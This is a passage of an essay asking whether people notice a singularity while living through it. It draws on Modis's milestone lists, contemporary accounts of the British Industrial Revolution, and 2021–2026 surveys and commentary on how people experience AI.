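In 2012 Modis himself asked whether the crowding of recent milestones might be "simply a matter of perception". He recalls getting the passage into print over the editor's vehement objections. He now thinks the idea is partly true but does not overturn his results. He argues that the very greatest events of a 700,000-year period will probably keep their importance. His forecasts also depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and he doubts that people have forgotten any comparable events in so short a time.

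This deals with forgotten events better than with overrated ones. Modis says people recognised the importance of the internet and AI instantly, but the woman who recommended Facebook was also sure of its importance.

His latest method could also create some of the pattern it is meant to test. He collected 128 events and sorted them into time periods that get geometrically longer towards the past. He then treated 14 clusters of events as equally important milestones, which is close to Schmidhuber's rule of giving equal space to ever longer periods. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the events, which Modis checked and edited. Because ChatGPT was trained on what people have written, its output probably reflects their preference for recent events.

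Modis does not expect a singularity. He thinks change follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and finally levels off. He pointed out that an exponential trend in his milestones would have produced new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but he had seen none. He had calculated earlier that the exponential pattern would also put more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. If memory favours recent events, compilers should have found it easy to name five new milestones, so their absence is stronger evidence against an exponential trend. But another compiler might have counted the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines.

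The S-curve had put the next two milestones at about 2033 and 2078. In his 2025 study, Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years earlier than forecast, and moved the following one from about 2078 to about 2050. Forecasts that change this much are little help in telling whether a singularity has begun.

### What memory cannot explain

Memory distorts a record only if somebody has to choose what to include. A census-taker in 1801 counted people regardless of how interesting they were. World population has grown from about one billion to more than eight billion since then, and selective memory can't explain that growth. Nor can it explain the rises in life expectancy and output per person after 1800, or the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers have to estimate the oldest figures, sometimes very roughly, but they don't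 leave out births they consider unimportant.

People still choose which series to plot, and when to stop. The chart Kurzweil prefers for extending the trend shows how long each communication technology took to reach mass use, which he defines as a quarter of the population in advanced countries. Anyone can check those times, but recent technologies would look faster on such a chart even if adoption had not sped up, because the slow ones would not be on it yet. In a chart drawn in 2005, a technology invented in 1990 could appear only if it had caught on within 15 years, while one from 1880 could have taken a century.

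Data that do not depend on memory, such as population and economic output, also support convergence less than the lists do. They show an enormous acceleration over the past few centuries, but population growth peaked in the 1960s, and Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that American output was no longer growing exponentially. Progress in computing could still cause a singularity, but the case for it would have to rest on evidence about computing rather than on a pattern going back to the first cells.

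Breakthroughs could also have become more frequent without converging on any date. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* had earlier suggested that the world produces about two breakthroughs per century for every billion people. That would mean about one a century in 1600, with roughly half a billion people, and 12 a century in 2000, with six billion. Its author guessed that population growth was the main cause of the speed-up in recorded history, and that memory exaggerated it. At ten billion people, there would be a breakthrough every five years. If the population then stopped growing, breakthroughs would keep coming at that rate, but people would probably still think the latest ones were arriving faster than ever.

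## Did people notice the Industrial Revolution while they lived through it?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks the singularity is already over, whereas Kurzweil and Schmidhuber searched the past for signs of one still to come. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (a physics term for every event that could have affected us by now), published in 2010, he wrote that people call it "the industrial revolution" or "the long nineteenth century", and that it had ended by the end of 1918. He called this idea a "semi-crank pet notion". Whether or not he is right, we can use the Industrial Revolution to test Kelly's claim that people would not notice such a great change, because historians can read what people wrote while Britain industrialised.

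### Shalizi's checklist

Shalizi listed six things that people expect of a singularity and wrote "Check" after each:

- technology that grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses cannot forecast far ahead
- a massive, disorienting transformation of human life, including how people think and how they organise their societies
- the end of age-old limits of space and time
- an embrace of the fusion of humans and machines
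- vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling people
- a relentless drive by those systems to expand

The systems he meant are markets and bureaucracies, which he thought treat people "like straw dogs", objects that worshippers in ancient China used in a ritual and then threw away.

The second item is most directly about how life felt, because disorientation is an experience. The third and fourth are partly about it. For example, timetables can show that journeys got shorter, but we need passengers' accounts to know whether distance seemed to disappear. A historian could check the other three items without diaries, except to learn how it felt to be treated like a straw dog. Shalizi offered no evidence for any of the six.

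DeLong took up the argument in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), and based it on what people do all day. Through most of history, typical people farmed, herded, spun, wove, dug and built. In the richest societies, few people still do such work, and those who do mostly control machines. The rest teach, nurse, entertain and organise one another. In a later introduction, DeLong dated "the real singularity" to between 1776 and 1914. But he also thought that at least a quarter of the world's people in 2013 still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had, so for them the singularity could hardly have been over by 1918. Similarly, when the economist J. W. Mason endorsed Shalizi's argument in *The Singularity Is Over*, a reader replied that the Industrial Revolution was still happening in countries such as China.

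The most serious objection to calling the Industrial Revolution a singularity is that no greater-than-human mind appeared, so it does not meet Vinge's definition. Shalizi conceded that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". They can do things no individual can, such as set millions of prices, but a market does not design a cleverer market the way Good's machine would design a better machine.

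In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), the computer scientist Masoud Makrehchi argues that no past transition was a true singularity, because people eventually brought each one under control with new laws and institutions. He proposes watching how quickly jobs, schools and the law adapt to AI. If they adapt within years, the change is ordinary, but if it overwhelms them within months, it may not be. Industrial Britain fits neither case, because it took decades to adapt. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769, and the Factory Act that kept children under nine out of most textile mills came 64 years later.

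### What the economists ruled out

The historian E. A. Wrigley (2010) thinks people at the time largely missed the Industrial Revolution. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, he calls it "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". A man in the street in the 1790s knew there was a revolution in France, but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through another one, which later generations would consider more important.

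Even the best economists of the time, including Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, thought that lasting growth was impossible. Production needs labour, capital and land, and people can increase the first two, but the amount of land is fixed. This had always limited growth before, because land supplied nearly everything, including grain for food, wool for cloth and wood for the charcoal used to smelt iron. As an economy grew, people had to farm worse land or work the good land harder, so each extra worker or pound of capital produced less. Wages and profits would fall until growth stopped. Ricardo thought that "the laws of nature" made this permanent.

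Coal was an exception to this rule because it supplied heat without using up woodland. According to Wrigley's shorter account for VoxEU, coal supplied about half the energy used in England and Wales in 1700–09 and about 61% in 1750–59. Coal was therefore already heating London when Smith explained in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) why growth had to end. But coal use per head had been doubling roughly every fifty years since Elizabethan times, and no single decade stood out. Coal also could not drive machinery until engineers had built good steam engines, which took most of the eighteenth century.

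A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* asked whether these forecasts had turned out dramatically wrong. Wrigley defends the economists on the grounds that they accurately described what had happened to every earlier boom. The historian Alan Macfarlane notes that Wrigley thought it was reasonable, until almost the middle of the nineteenth century, to fear that England would stagnate as Holland had after its long period of growth.

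By contrast, the historian Emma Griffin says in *Writing about Life Writing* (2022) that people living through the Industrial Revolution lacked our vocabulary for it but were "certainly aware of the unprecedented economic change".

She and Wrigley are mostly talking about different things. For Wrigley, the revolutionary part was that growth did not stop. Nobody in 1790 could have observed that, because the evidence was still in the future, but people could observe machines, towns and wages. Ricardo, for example, added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles* in 1821, in which he accepted that workers were often right to think machines harmed them, but he still expected growth to end.

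### Growth that was too slow to feel

Modern estimates suggest there was very little growth for Smith or Ricardo to notice. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, compared British output per worker with what workers' earnings could buy.

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | What earnings could buy (1770 = 100) | Around this time |
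|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | Arkwright and James Watt have just patented their machines |
| 1790 | 104 | 109 | revolution in France |
| 1810 | 119 | 110 | war with France; machine-breaking begins in 1811 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | handloom weavers number 240,000 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opens |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | workers campaign for the vote |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | coal supplies over 90% of energy |

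Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770. Someone who started work in 1770 and lived until 1830 saw it rise by a quarter in all, and it fell for part of that time.

Those years were unusual because wages did not fall when the population grew quickly. Between 1770 and 1820, the population grew by 1.13% a year. Crafts estimates that the older economy could support growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling. By 1820 the faster growth had made the population about 35% larger than that limit allowed, and in earlier times each extra 1% of population had cut wages by about 0.7%. Wages should therefore have fallen by about a quarter, but they rose by 12%. An economist with two centuries of data can see this as a triumph, but a labourer in 1820 had no way to notice that his wages would otherwise have fallen.

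Other measures show similarly slow growth. In *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022), Stephen Broadberry puts the growth of output per person at 0.44% a year in the second half of the eighteenth century and 0.74% in the first half of the nineteenth. The second rate is slightly lower than in the half-century after the Black Death, when the survivors had more land each, but this time the population was growing too. Broadberry concludes that the Industrial Revolution had less to do with growing faster than with avoiding years in which the economy shrank, which would also be hard for people to see. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that English productivity began to grow in about 1600, rising by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

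Steam power, the most famous invention of the period, did little for productivity at first. Crafts estimates that it added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1800, and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution reached 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after Watt's patent. The economists Smith, Ricardo and Malthus had all died by 1834, before that increase.

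### What people could see

Handloom weavers didn't need national averages to notice the Industrial Revolution, because they could see it in their own pay and jobs. Machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful, so weavers were in demand, and their average pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 weavers' pay was back to 75 pence. By 1850, more than four-fifths of their jobs had gone.

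The Luddites are the best-known people to object to the machines. From 1811 they broke into workshops in the English Midlands and North and smashed equipment, and in 1812 Parliament made this punishable by death. Their complaints were specific. Framework knitters in Nottinghamshire attacked stocking frames, which had been invented over two hundred years earlier, because employers were using them to make shoddy goods with untrained labour. In Yorkshire, the men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears attacked new frames that did the same job. One letter signed in Ned Ludd's name demanded an end to machinery "hurtful to commonality", not all machinery. In the Captain Swing riots of the early 1830s, farm labourers similarly destroyed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work.

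Some observers saw a more general change. The statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that the progress of British manufactures over thirty years "exceeds all credibility". In the same year, a character in William Wordsworth's poem *The Excursion* said he had lived to see "a new and unforeseen creation rise". In his 1829 essay "Signs of the Times", Thomas Carlyle called the period "the Age of Machinery" and described the shuttle dropping from the weaver's fingers into iron ones that worked faster. But he worried most that people had become "mechanical in head and in heart", and now trusted organisations and procedures more than individual effort or faith. This is close to the item about mentality on Shalizi's list, which Shalizi wrote 181 years later.

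At least one writer also expected the growth to continue. In January 1830, the historian Thomas Macaulay imagined a Britain of 1930 with fifty million people, better fed and housed than people in his own day, and machines "constructed on principles yet undiscovered" in every house. This was close to what happened. He added that many people would think him insane if he prophesied such things, so he evidently did not think the view was common.

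Later that year, the young actress Fanny Kemble rode on the new Liverpool and Manchester line beside its engineer, George Stephenson. She wrote that the feeling of flying was "strange beyond description", but that she was not in the least afraid. The poet Heinrich Heine, who saw new lines open from Paris in 1843, thought that railways had killed space and left people with only time. He was describing Shalizi's third item as it happened. In 1860 the novelist William Thackeray compared people who remembered life before the railways to "Father Noah and his family out of the Ark". The railways had spread across Britain in about twenty years, so these people could compare life before and after from memory.

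A person could notice the machines and still deny that they had changed ordinary life. By the middle of the nineteenth century, writers across the political spectrum were debating the "Condition of England". Griffin quotes a bleak version of the continuity view from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who knew the economy was changing but thought inventions had only let more people live "the same life of drudgery and imprisonment".

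The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the acceleration. Born in 1838, he wrote in his autobiography that an American boy of 1854 "stood nearer the year 1 than to the year 1900" in most of what he knew and believed. He estimated that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, while engineers learned to get more power from each ton. In a 1909 essay, he divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, a span of 300 years, so the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, bringing human thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

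The square roots make no sense, because the result depends on the units. If Adams had counted in months, his series would have ended in 1905, before he wrote the essay. But his sense that things were speeding up did not depend on the formula, and he had it during Shalizi's period.

### When the revolution got its name

The French Revolution had a name almost at once, but the Industrial Revolution took much longer to get one, at least in English. A French diplomat, Louis-Guillaume Otto, used the phrase "industrial revolution" in 1799, but about France. Friedrich Engels applied it to England in 1845, in *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, and remarked that people were "only now beginning" to recognise its historical importance. He wrote in German, and no English translation appeared until the 1880s. The phrase became standard in English after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures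 were published posthumously in 1884, more than a century after Arkwright's patent.

Carlyle called his time "the Age of Machinery" in 1829, so the late arrival of the name "Industrial Revolution" does not prove that people were late to recognize the change. But Carlyle was describing what surrounded him. Toynbee, writing later, described an event with a beginning, which he could compare with what came before and after.

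### What workers wrote about their lives

Most of the people quoted so far were educated and had leisure to think about the times they lived in. For *Liberty's Dawn* (2014), Griffin read about 350 autobiographies by working people who lived during the Industrial Revolution. Some were published books, and others were notebooks kept in local record offices.

The most prominent change in the autobiographies was that there was more work. In her summary, *Working class autobiography in the industrial revolution* (2013), Griffin explains that in farming districts even blacksmiths and shoemakers were often short of work, because their neighbours could not afford to pay them. Industrial towns needed people to dig coal, put up buildings and drive carts as well as to run the machines, and these workers could pay for bread and boots. One man found a job just weighing goods. Many workers had year-round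 work for the first time.

The writers also valued what they could do after work. In a city, a man could go to night school, join a union, choose his own church or get drunk, all out of his employer's sight. William Aitken, who campaigned for the vote in Manchester, called his fellow campaigners the "sons of freedom".

Courtship changed too. According to The Victorian Web's account of the book, couples before about 1790 tended to save up and marry in their late twenties, while later couples were more impulsive because they could expect to find work. Four of the men gave up apprenticeships to marry, and in about 1840 one writer's daughter, a dressmaker who had earned wages for ten years, married against her father's wishes. The historian Pat Hudson (2013), in a review of *Liberty's Dawn*, thinks Griffin has too few early memoirs to be sure how sexual behaviour changed, but points out that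 people in general were marrying younger at the time, which fits the stories.

For children, Griffin calls the period a "disaster". Robert Collyer was working 13 hours a day in a mill by the age of eight.

One of the autobiographies shows how small a part industry could play in a life story. John Lincoln, born in 1777, worked as a farm servant and footman in East Anglia until a friend wrote to him in 1807 about jobs at the Royal Arsenal in Woolwich. He found the work there light and the pay very good, at one point 38 shillings a week. When peace came in 1814, the arsenal laid him off, and he went back to Norfolk and spent the rest of his life as a poor day labourer. He told all this mainly to explain how he came to God, and most of the second half of his memoir is about his conversion and preaching. Lincoln noticed the good job and its end, but in the 1830s he would probably have named his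 conversion as the great change he had lived through.

### Who is missing

In *Through the Mill*, the economic historian Jane Humphries doubts that these writers represent their class. People who write their life stories have often done well, and some of the titles reflect this, such as *Climbing the Ladder* and *Onward and Upward*. Only 12 of the writers born in the countryside remained farm workers, far fewer than would be expected from the censuses. Humphries thinks Benjamin Shaw is more typical. He worked for years in textile mills, lost a leg, buried his wife and four of his children, and wrote that he had "wrought hard" and "lived poor".

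Hardly any of the writers were women. Griffin later studied almost 700 autobiographies by people born between 1830 and 1903, about a third of them women. These often describe the same male freedom from the family's point of view. Molly Murphy's father, a factory foreman, resigned after leading a failed strike and said he would never be "a bosses man" again. His daughter thought this "just silly" for a man with a large family to feed. Among almost 500 writers who grew up with a father, fewer than half gave clear evidence that he worked steadily and shared all his pay.

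People have long argued about whether the Industrial Revolution made workers better off. Victorian critics and many later historians thought that the first generations gained little or nothing. Wage estimates vary. Griffin's *Diets, Hunger and Living Standards during the British Industrial Revolution* (2018) cites an influential series by the economist Charles Feinstein in which real wages rose by just under 40% between 1780 and 1850, though Feinstein himself drew a gloomy conclusion. In another series, farm labourers' wages rose by 50% and building craftsmen's by 70% between the 1800s and the 1850s.

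Griffin also compared several hundred family budgets, which gentlemen had collected from their poorer neighbours. In the 1790s, farm families spent about three-quarters of their income on food, and more than half of it on bread alone. They still did in the 1830s and 1840s, when factory families had more than twice as much money per person and spent less than a quarter of it on bread.

These figures no longer seemed to support Griffin's optimism once she went back to the autobiographies to see who had gone hungry. *Inequality needs to be put at the heart of our understanding* reports that about 40% of the rural writers remembered going without food, but so did 20% of the industrial ones. In the towns, this was usually because the father earned enough but spent the money before it reached his wife. The gentlemen had assumed that men handed over their wages, and Griffin had adopted that assumption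 when she used their numbers. A husband and wife in the same house could therefore have disagreed about whether industry had improved their lives.

The budgets also help explain how people noticed the change. A farm labourer who stayed in his village would have found little difference between his dinners in 1795 and 1840, but if he moved to a factory town, he could find a different way of life within a week. Because people discovered industrial life by travelling to it, they could easily see that towns were different from villages, but it was harder to see that the whole country was changing.

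We cannot be sure from the autobiographies when each writer realised this. Most of them wrote late in life, with decades of hindsight, and chose which events to include, just as the compilers of milestones did.

### Would a faster change be easier to recognise?

People in Britain noticed machines, lost trades and new freedoms decades before they had good reason to believe that growth would last, partly because growth was so slow. Suppose harvests, wars and slumps could push output 5% above or below its trend. A 10% rise might then mean only that a good year had followed a bad one. Trend growth of 0.4% a year takes about 24 years to add 10% to output, while "explosive" growth of 30% a year takes about four months.

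Faster change would also have pushed events closer together. Handloom weavers' pay took sixty years to rise and fall, so few weavers saw both. At ten times the speed, it would have taken six years. A boy who began a seven-year apprenticeship while pay was still low would have seen it nearly quadruple and then collapse before he finished. Spinning mills, power looms and railways would all have arrived within about six years of one another, so people could hardly have treated them as separate news.

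Unlike Smith, people today also have regular economic statistics, the word "singularity" and the Industrial Revolution as a comparison. But past experience could still mislead them, as it misled Smith, who expected growth to stop because it always had. After two centuries of growth, people might see it speed up and expect another Industrial Revolution, with decades to get used to it. Parliament passed the 1833 Factory Act 64 years after Arkwright's patent, and if change had come ten times faster, it would have had a little over six years to respond.

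## Do people living with today's AI say that life has changed?

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that a change much faster than the Industrial Revolution had already begun: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought people were close to building superintelligence, and he found the experience so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

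Altman's explanation was that people quickly get used to things. People who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he said, meaning the least that anyone will accept. He expected the rest of the singularity to feel "impressive but manageable". Like Kelly, he pictured progress as a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He asked readers to compare how a description of 2025's AI would have sounded in 2020 with how the years in between had actually felt.

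Altman had a business interest in both parts of this claim. A takeoff is a reason to invest in OpenAI, and a gentle one gives governments less reason to restrict it. The AI blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought much of the essay amounted to "don't regulate me". But others can check the claim. If Altman is right, AI should be improving very fast by objective measures while most people say their lives are much the same. And if that is because they have grown used to AI, the people who use it most should be the least amazed by it.

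### AI's progress by late 2026

Altman predicted that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and in mathematics they did. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalled how quickly this happened. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. That autumn, AI took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward.

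AI companies were also using AI to build better AI, which is the loop Good described in 1965. Patel cites an estimate by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of this acceleration.

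AI researchers still talk about an intelligence explosion as a future event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave a chance of around 20% that an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50%. The AI of 2026 is therefore at most an early stage of a singularity, so how people feel about it is weak evidence of how they would feel about machines that outdid them at everything.

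### Survey answers before and after ChatGPT

Since late 2021, the polling company Ipsos has been asking people in many countries whether they agree that products and services using AI "have profoundly changed my daily life in the past 3-5 years". The first survey covered 19,504 adults in 28 countries and finished on 3 December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, according to the World Economic Forum's *5 charts that show what people around the world think about AI* (2022). The figures in this table come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

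| Ipsos survey | AI has profoundly changed my daily life | AI will profoundly change it in 3–5 years | AI products make me nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (asked in late 2021) | 49% | 60% | 39% |
| 2023 | 49% | 66% | 52% |
| 2024 | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| 2025 | 53% | 67% | 52% |

In the newest survey, which Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* summarises, 54% across 32 countries said that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives.

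In the first survey, taken before ChatGPT was released, about half of people already said that AI had changed their lives. They may have been thinking of maps, translation apps or the recommendations on their phones. By the second survey, after ChatGPT's release, the share of people who were nervous about AI had risen by 13 points and more people expected their lives to change, but the share who said their lives had already changed was the same. People had noticed ChatGPT but didn't think it had changed their daily lives much.

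The share has risen by only five points since then, and some of that may be because Ipsos did not survey the same countries each year. AI could still have been transforming lives throughout this period, because the question covers only the past three to five years. Someone whose life AI transformed in 2018 could agree in 2022 but should disagree in 2026 unless something else had changed. The share who agreed would therefore stay the same if AI transformed people's lives at a steady rate, and rise only if that rate increased. In practice, few people are likely to check the dates so carefully.

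Another way to test Altman's claim is to compare what people expected with what they later reported. In late 2021, 60% of people surveyed by Ipsos expected a profound change within three to five years. That period is almost over, and 54% say they have had one. The Ipsos figures fit two explanations: the change may have come more slowly than people expected, or it may have come and felt ordinary.

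### Differences between countries

Responses vary very widely around the worldwide average. Ipsos (2025) interviewed 23,216 adults under 75 in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025.

| Country | Life has changed, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Expect it to change in 3–5 years, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 72% | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Malaysia | 71% | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| South Korea | 73% | 71% | 75% | 80% |
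| India | 63% | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| Japan | 36% | 43% | 43% | 60% |
| United States | 34% | 37% | 39% | 57% |
| Great Britain | 34% | 38% | 35% | 52% |
| Canada | 34% | 37% | 33% | 56% |

Thais were about twice as likely as Americans to say that AI had changed their lives, even though many of the world's leading AI companies are American. Part of the reason for such gaps may be that people in some countries use AI more. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey of 48,340 people in which over 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. But both surveys were online, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than average. People in some countries are also more likely than others to agree with any statement a pollster gives them.

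Changes within one country are easier to interpret. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026), a study with Ipsos, found that chatbot use in the United States rose from 20% to 40% between 2023 and 2025, while the share of Americans who said AI had profoundly changed their daily lives rose by only five points. In Europe chatbot use rose from 34% to 57%, while the British figure rose by one point. Most new users evidently did not think a chatbot had transformed their lives.

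### How Americans feel about it

None of these answers shows how life feels. A translator who has lost most of her clients and a student who finishes his homework in half the time could both agree that AI has profoundly changed their daily lives.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026, came closer to asking about feelings. About half of the adults used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Three in ten adults, or about three-fifths of chatbot users, said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% of adults said that chatbots hurt it. But few reported any effect on their happiness or relationships. The most common answer to both questions was that chatbots neither helped nor hurt.

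Altman would predict this, though people may not know what has affected them. The nurse's brother from earlier, who thought he was bored with other people because he was getting older, would have answered "neither". So might someone whose relationships had changed without getting better or worse.

About two-thirds of the same people thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. The share who had heard a lot about AI had roughly doubled since 2022, from 26% to about half. Americans can therefore feel that AI is advancing very fast without feeling that their own lives are changing quickly.

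They also expected AI to affect other people more than themselves. Four in ten thought it would be bad for society over the next 20 years, but 31% thought it would be bad for them personally. The 2025 Ipsos survey found a wider gap across 30 countries, where 35% expected AI to make their country's job market worse and only 16% expected it to make their own job worse. If people believe the upheaval will mostly affect others, a survey can find widespread alarm about AI but very little sense of personal change.

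### Mathematicians, programmers and everyone else

Some people were much more affected. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Steven Strogatz said on Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* that it "really does feel like a historic moment" and that the stakes for the future of mathematics were high. He recognised a turning point in his profession while it was under way, which Kelly thought people could not do.

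Patel, who is not a mathematician, changed his mind after watching what happened to mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He reasoned that today's models are even better suited to AI research than to mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the ideas that help them understand it, while AI companies mostly just want to know which training recipe works, and machines can test recipes as persistently as they test conjectures.

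Some people who followed the same events thought they meant less. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, wrote that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem without needing to do any of the things Ord listed. In another interview, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that AI was making papers richer and broader but not deeper. They disagree about what AI's results mean for the future, but none of them doubts that something large has happened to mathematics.

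Programming has changed quickly at AI companies. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer of 2026 to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. They very likely noticed the change. But not everyone who uses AI daily is impressed. A reader named Jim asked Patel (2026) whether he had a real job in which he used AI "in and day out", because Jim did, and "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel partly agreed, saying he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive because of it, and that people who expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work misunderstand what jobs involve.

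The general public expects much less from AI than specialists do. Stanford HAI describes a project that asked AI experts and members of the public for the same 68 forecasts. The two groups agreed only 9% of the time on what AI would be able to do, and when they disagreed, the public usually expected slower progress. Many people have not followed the subject closely. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries had heard or read a lot about AI.

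These accounts are evidence against habit as the main reason life seems normal. If people stopped being amazed because they got used to AI, those who had used it longest and most intensively should be the calmest. Jim may be an example, but Strogatz and Patel, who had followed AI far more closely than most people, were more struck by it in 2026 than before. Zvi, who writes about AI constantly, objected in 2025 to Altman's remark that "most of us are pretty used to it". He asked who "us" was, and said he was not used to OpenAI's newest model and had not had time to work out everything it could do.

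Podcasters and bloggers are a poor sample, because people unimpressed by AI are unlikely to write about it every week. Altman could also reply that each wonder becomes routine, and that close observers stay amazed only because they hear about the next one sooner. Patel's own history of AI in mathematics fits this pattern. A gold medal at the Olympiad seemed extraordinary in 2025, and a year later it was just a step toward the Millennium Prize.

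### Why daily life can lag behind

Much of the gap between what AI can do and what people notice is probably due to slow adoption, even at OpenAI. In October 2025, Altman told Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* that he dreaded the first and last hours of his day because of the flood of messages on Slack, the company's office chat program. He thought AI agents could probably handle most of this work, but OpenAI was still "very far" from having such a system for its own staff. Nobody had tried to build one because people get stuck in their own ways of doing things, not because the models weren't good enough. If OpenAI has been slow to use AI in its own office work, it is not surprising that a dentist's office looks much as it did in 2020.

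Cowen said he had once expected two or three people with AI to be running a billion-dollar company within a year, but now expected it to take two and a half years. He said he had perhaps become more pessimistic about humans, though not about AI. Altman agreed that society might take much longer to get comfortable with AI making decisions than AI would take to get good at making them. People might insist on a human doctor even if the AI doctor was better.

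Tao made a similar point at an event on OpenAI's forum in March 2026. He compared mathematics to a country that has invented the car but still has roads meant for horses. He said that fitting AI into the old way of working was a little awkward, and he expected more progress once mathematicians had ways of working designed for it.

The number of hours people spend on tasks that AI can speed up also limits how much it can change their lives. Suppose an office worker spends eight hours of a 40-hour week writing reports, and AI lets her do it ten times faster. She saves just over seven hours a week, which she will certainly notice. If the AI then becomes ten times faster again, she saves only about 43 minutes more. Both improvements are tenfold, but only the first changes her week. The second would matter to her only if AI could also take over the meetings, phone calls and train journeys that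 fill the other 32 hours.

Something like this may explain an exchange that Zvi quotes. Altman wrote that scientists were already saying AI made them two or three times more productive, and Robin Hanson asked whether their wages should then also be two or three times higher. Pay can take years to catch up with productivity, so wages that lag behind do not disprove the scientists' reports. But a scientist who writes code three times faster does not necessarily make three times as many discoveries, because her experiments may take as long as before.

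Exposure to AI is also very uneven. Gottfried and colleagues found that three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with about four in ten or fewer of those under 50. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

Others use AI without realising it. One in ten Americans could not say whether they had ever read an AI summary at the top of their search results. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, only 44% of Americans thought they knew which products and services use AI. People who do not know that AI picks their route home or screens their job applications can hardly credit or blame it for changing their lives.

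Most of AI's achievements have also happened on screens. A reader of Zvi's post thought AI did not seem weird because it did not yet have a body. The reader expected the real weirdness to begin when you could call a plumber and have five drones arrive with a plumbing snake and fix the problem in under half an hour. Altman thought robots that can do physical tasks might arrive in 2027. If they do, people who have never used a chatbot will see them in the street.

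Zvi thought that what Altman called getting used to AI was mostly ignoring it. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Agnes Callard, he said that life comes at people "15 minutes at a time". They are busy, so they pick up one or two uses for AI, take them for granted and never find out what else it can do. People who have really got used to AI should be able to cope with more of it, as Altman expected, but those who have only been ignoring it may be shocked when it does something they cannot ignore, such as taking their job.

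Zvi also doubted that the calm proved anything. He argued that the world would look weird only once superintelligence was actually built, and he called the present the "calm before the storm". Both he and Altman would therefore expect people in 2026 to say that life is much the same, so we cannot tell from the surveys which of them is right about later years.

### Could a takeoff be boring?

A takeoff that lasted for years might bore people, because hardly anyone can stay excited about the same thing for more than a few weeks. People might stay gripped by a singularity that took two weeks, but if it took two years, most of them would be bored for much of that time, even though those might be the two most important years in human history. They would still go to work and would probably skip some of the articles about it.

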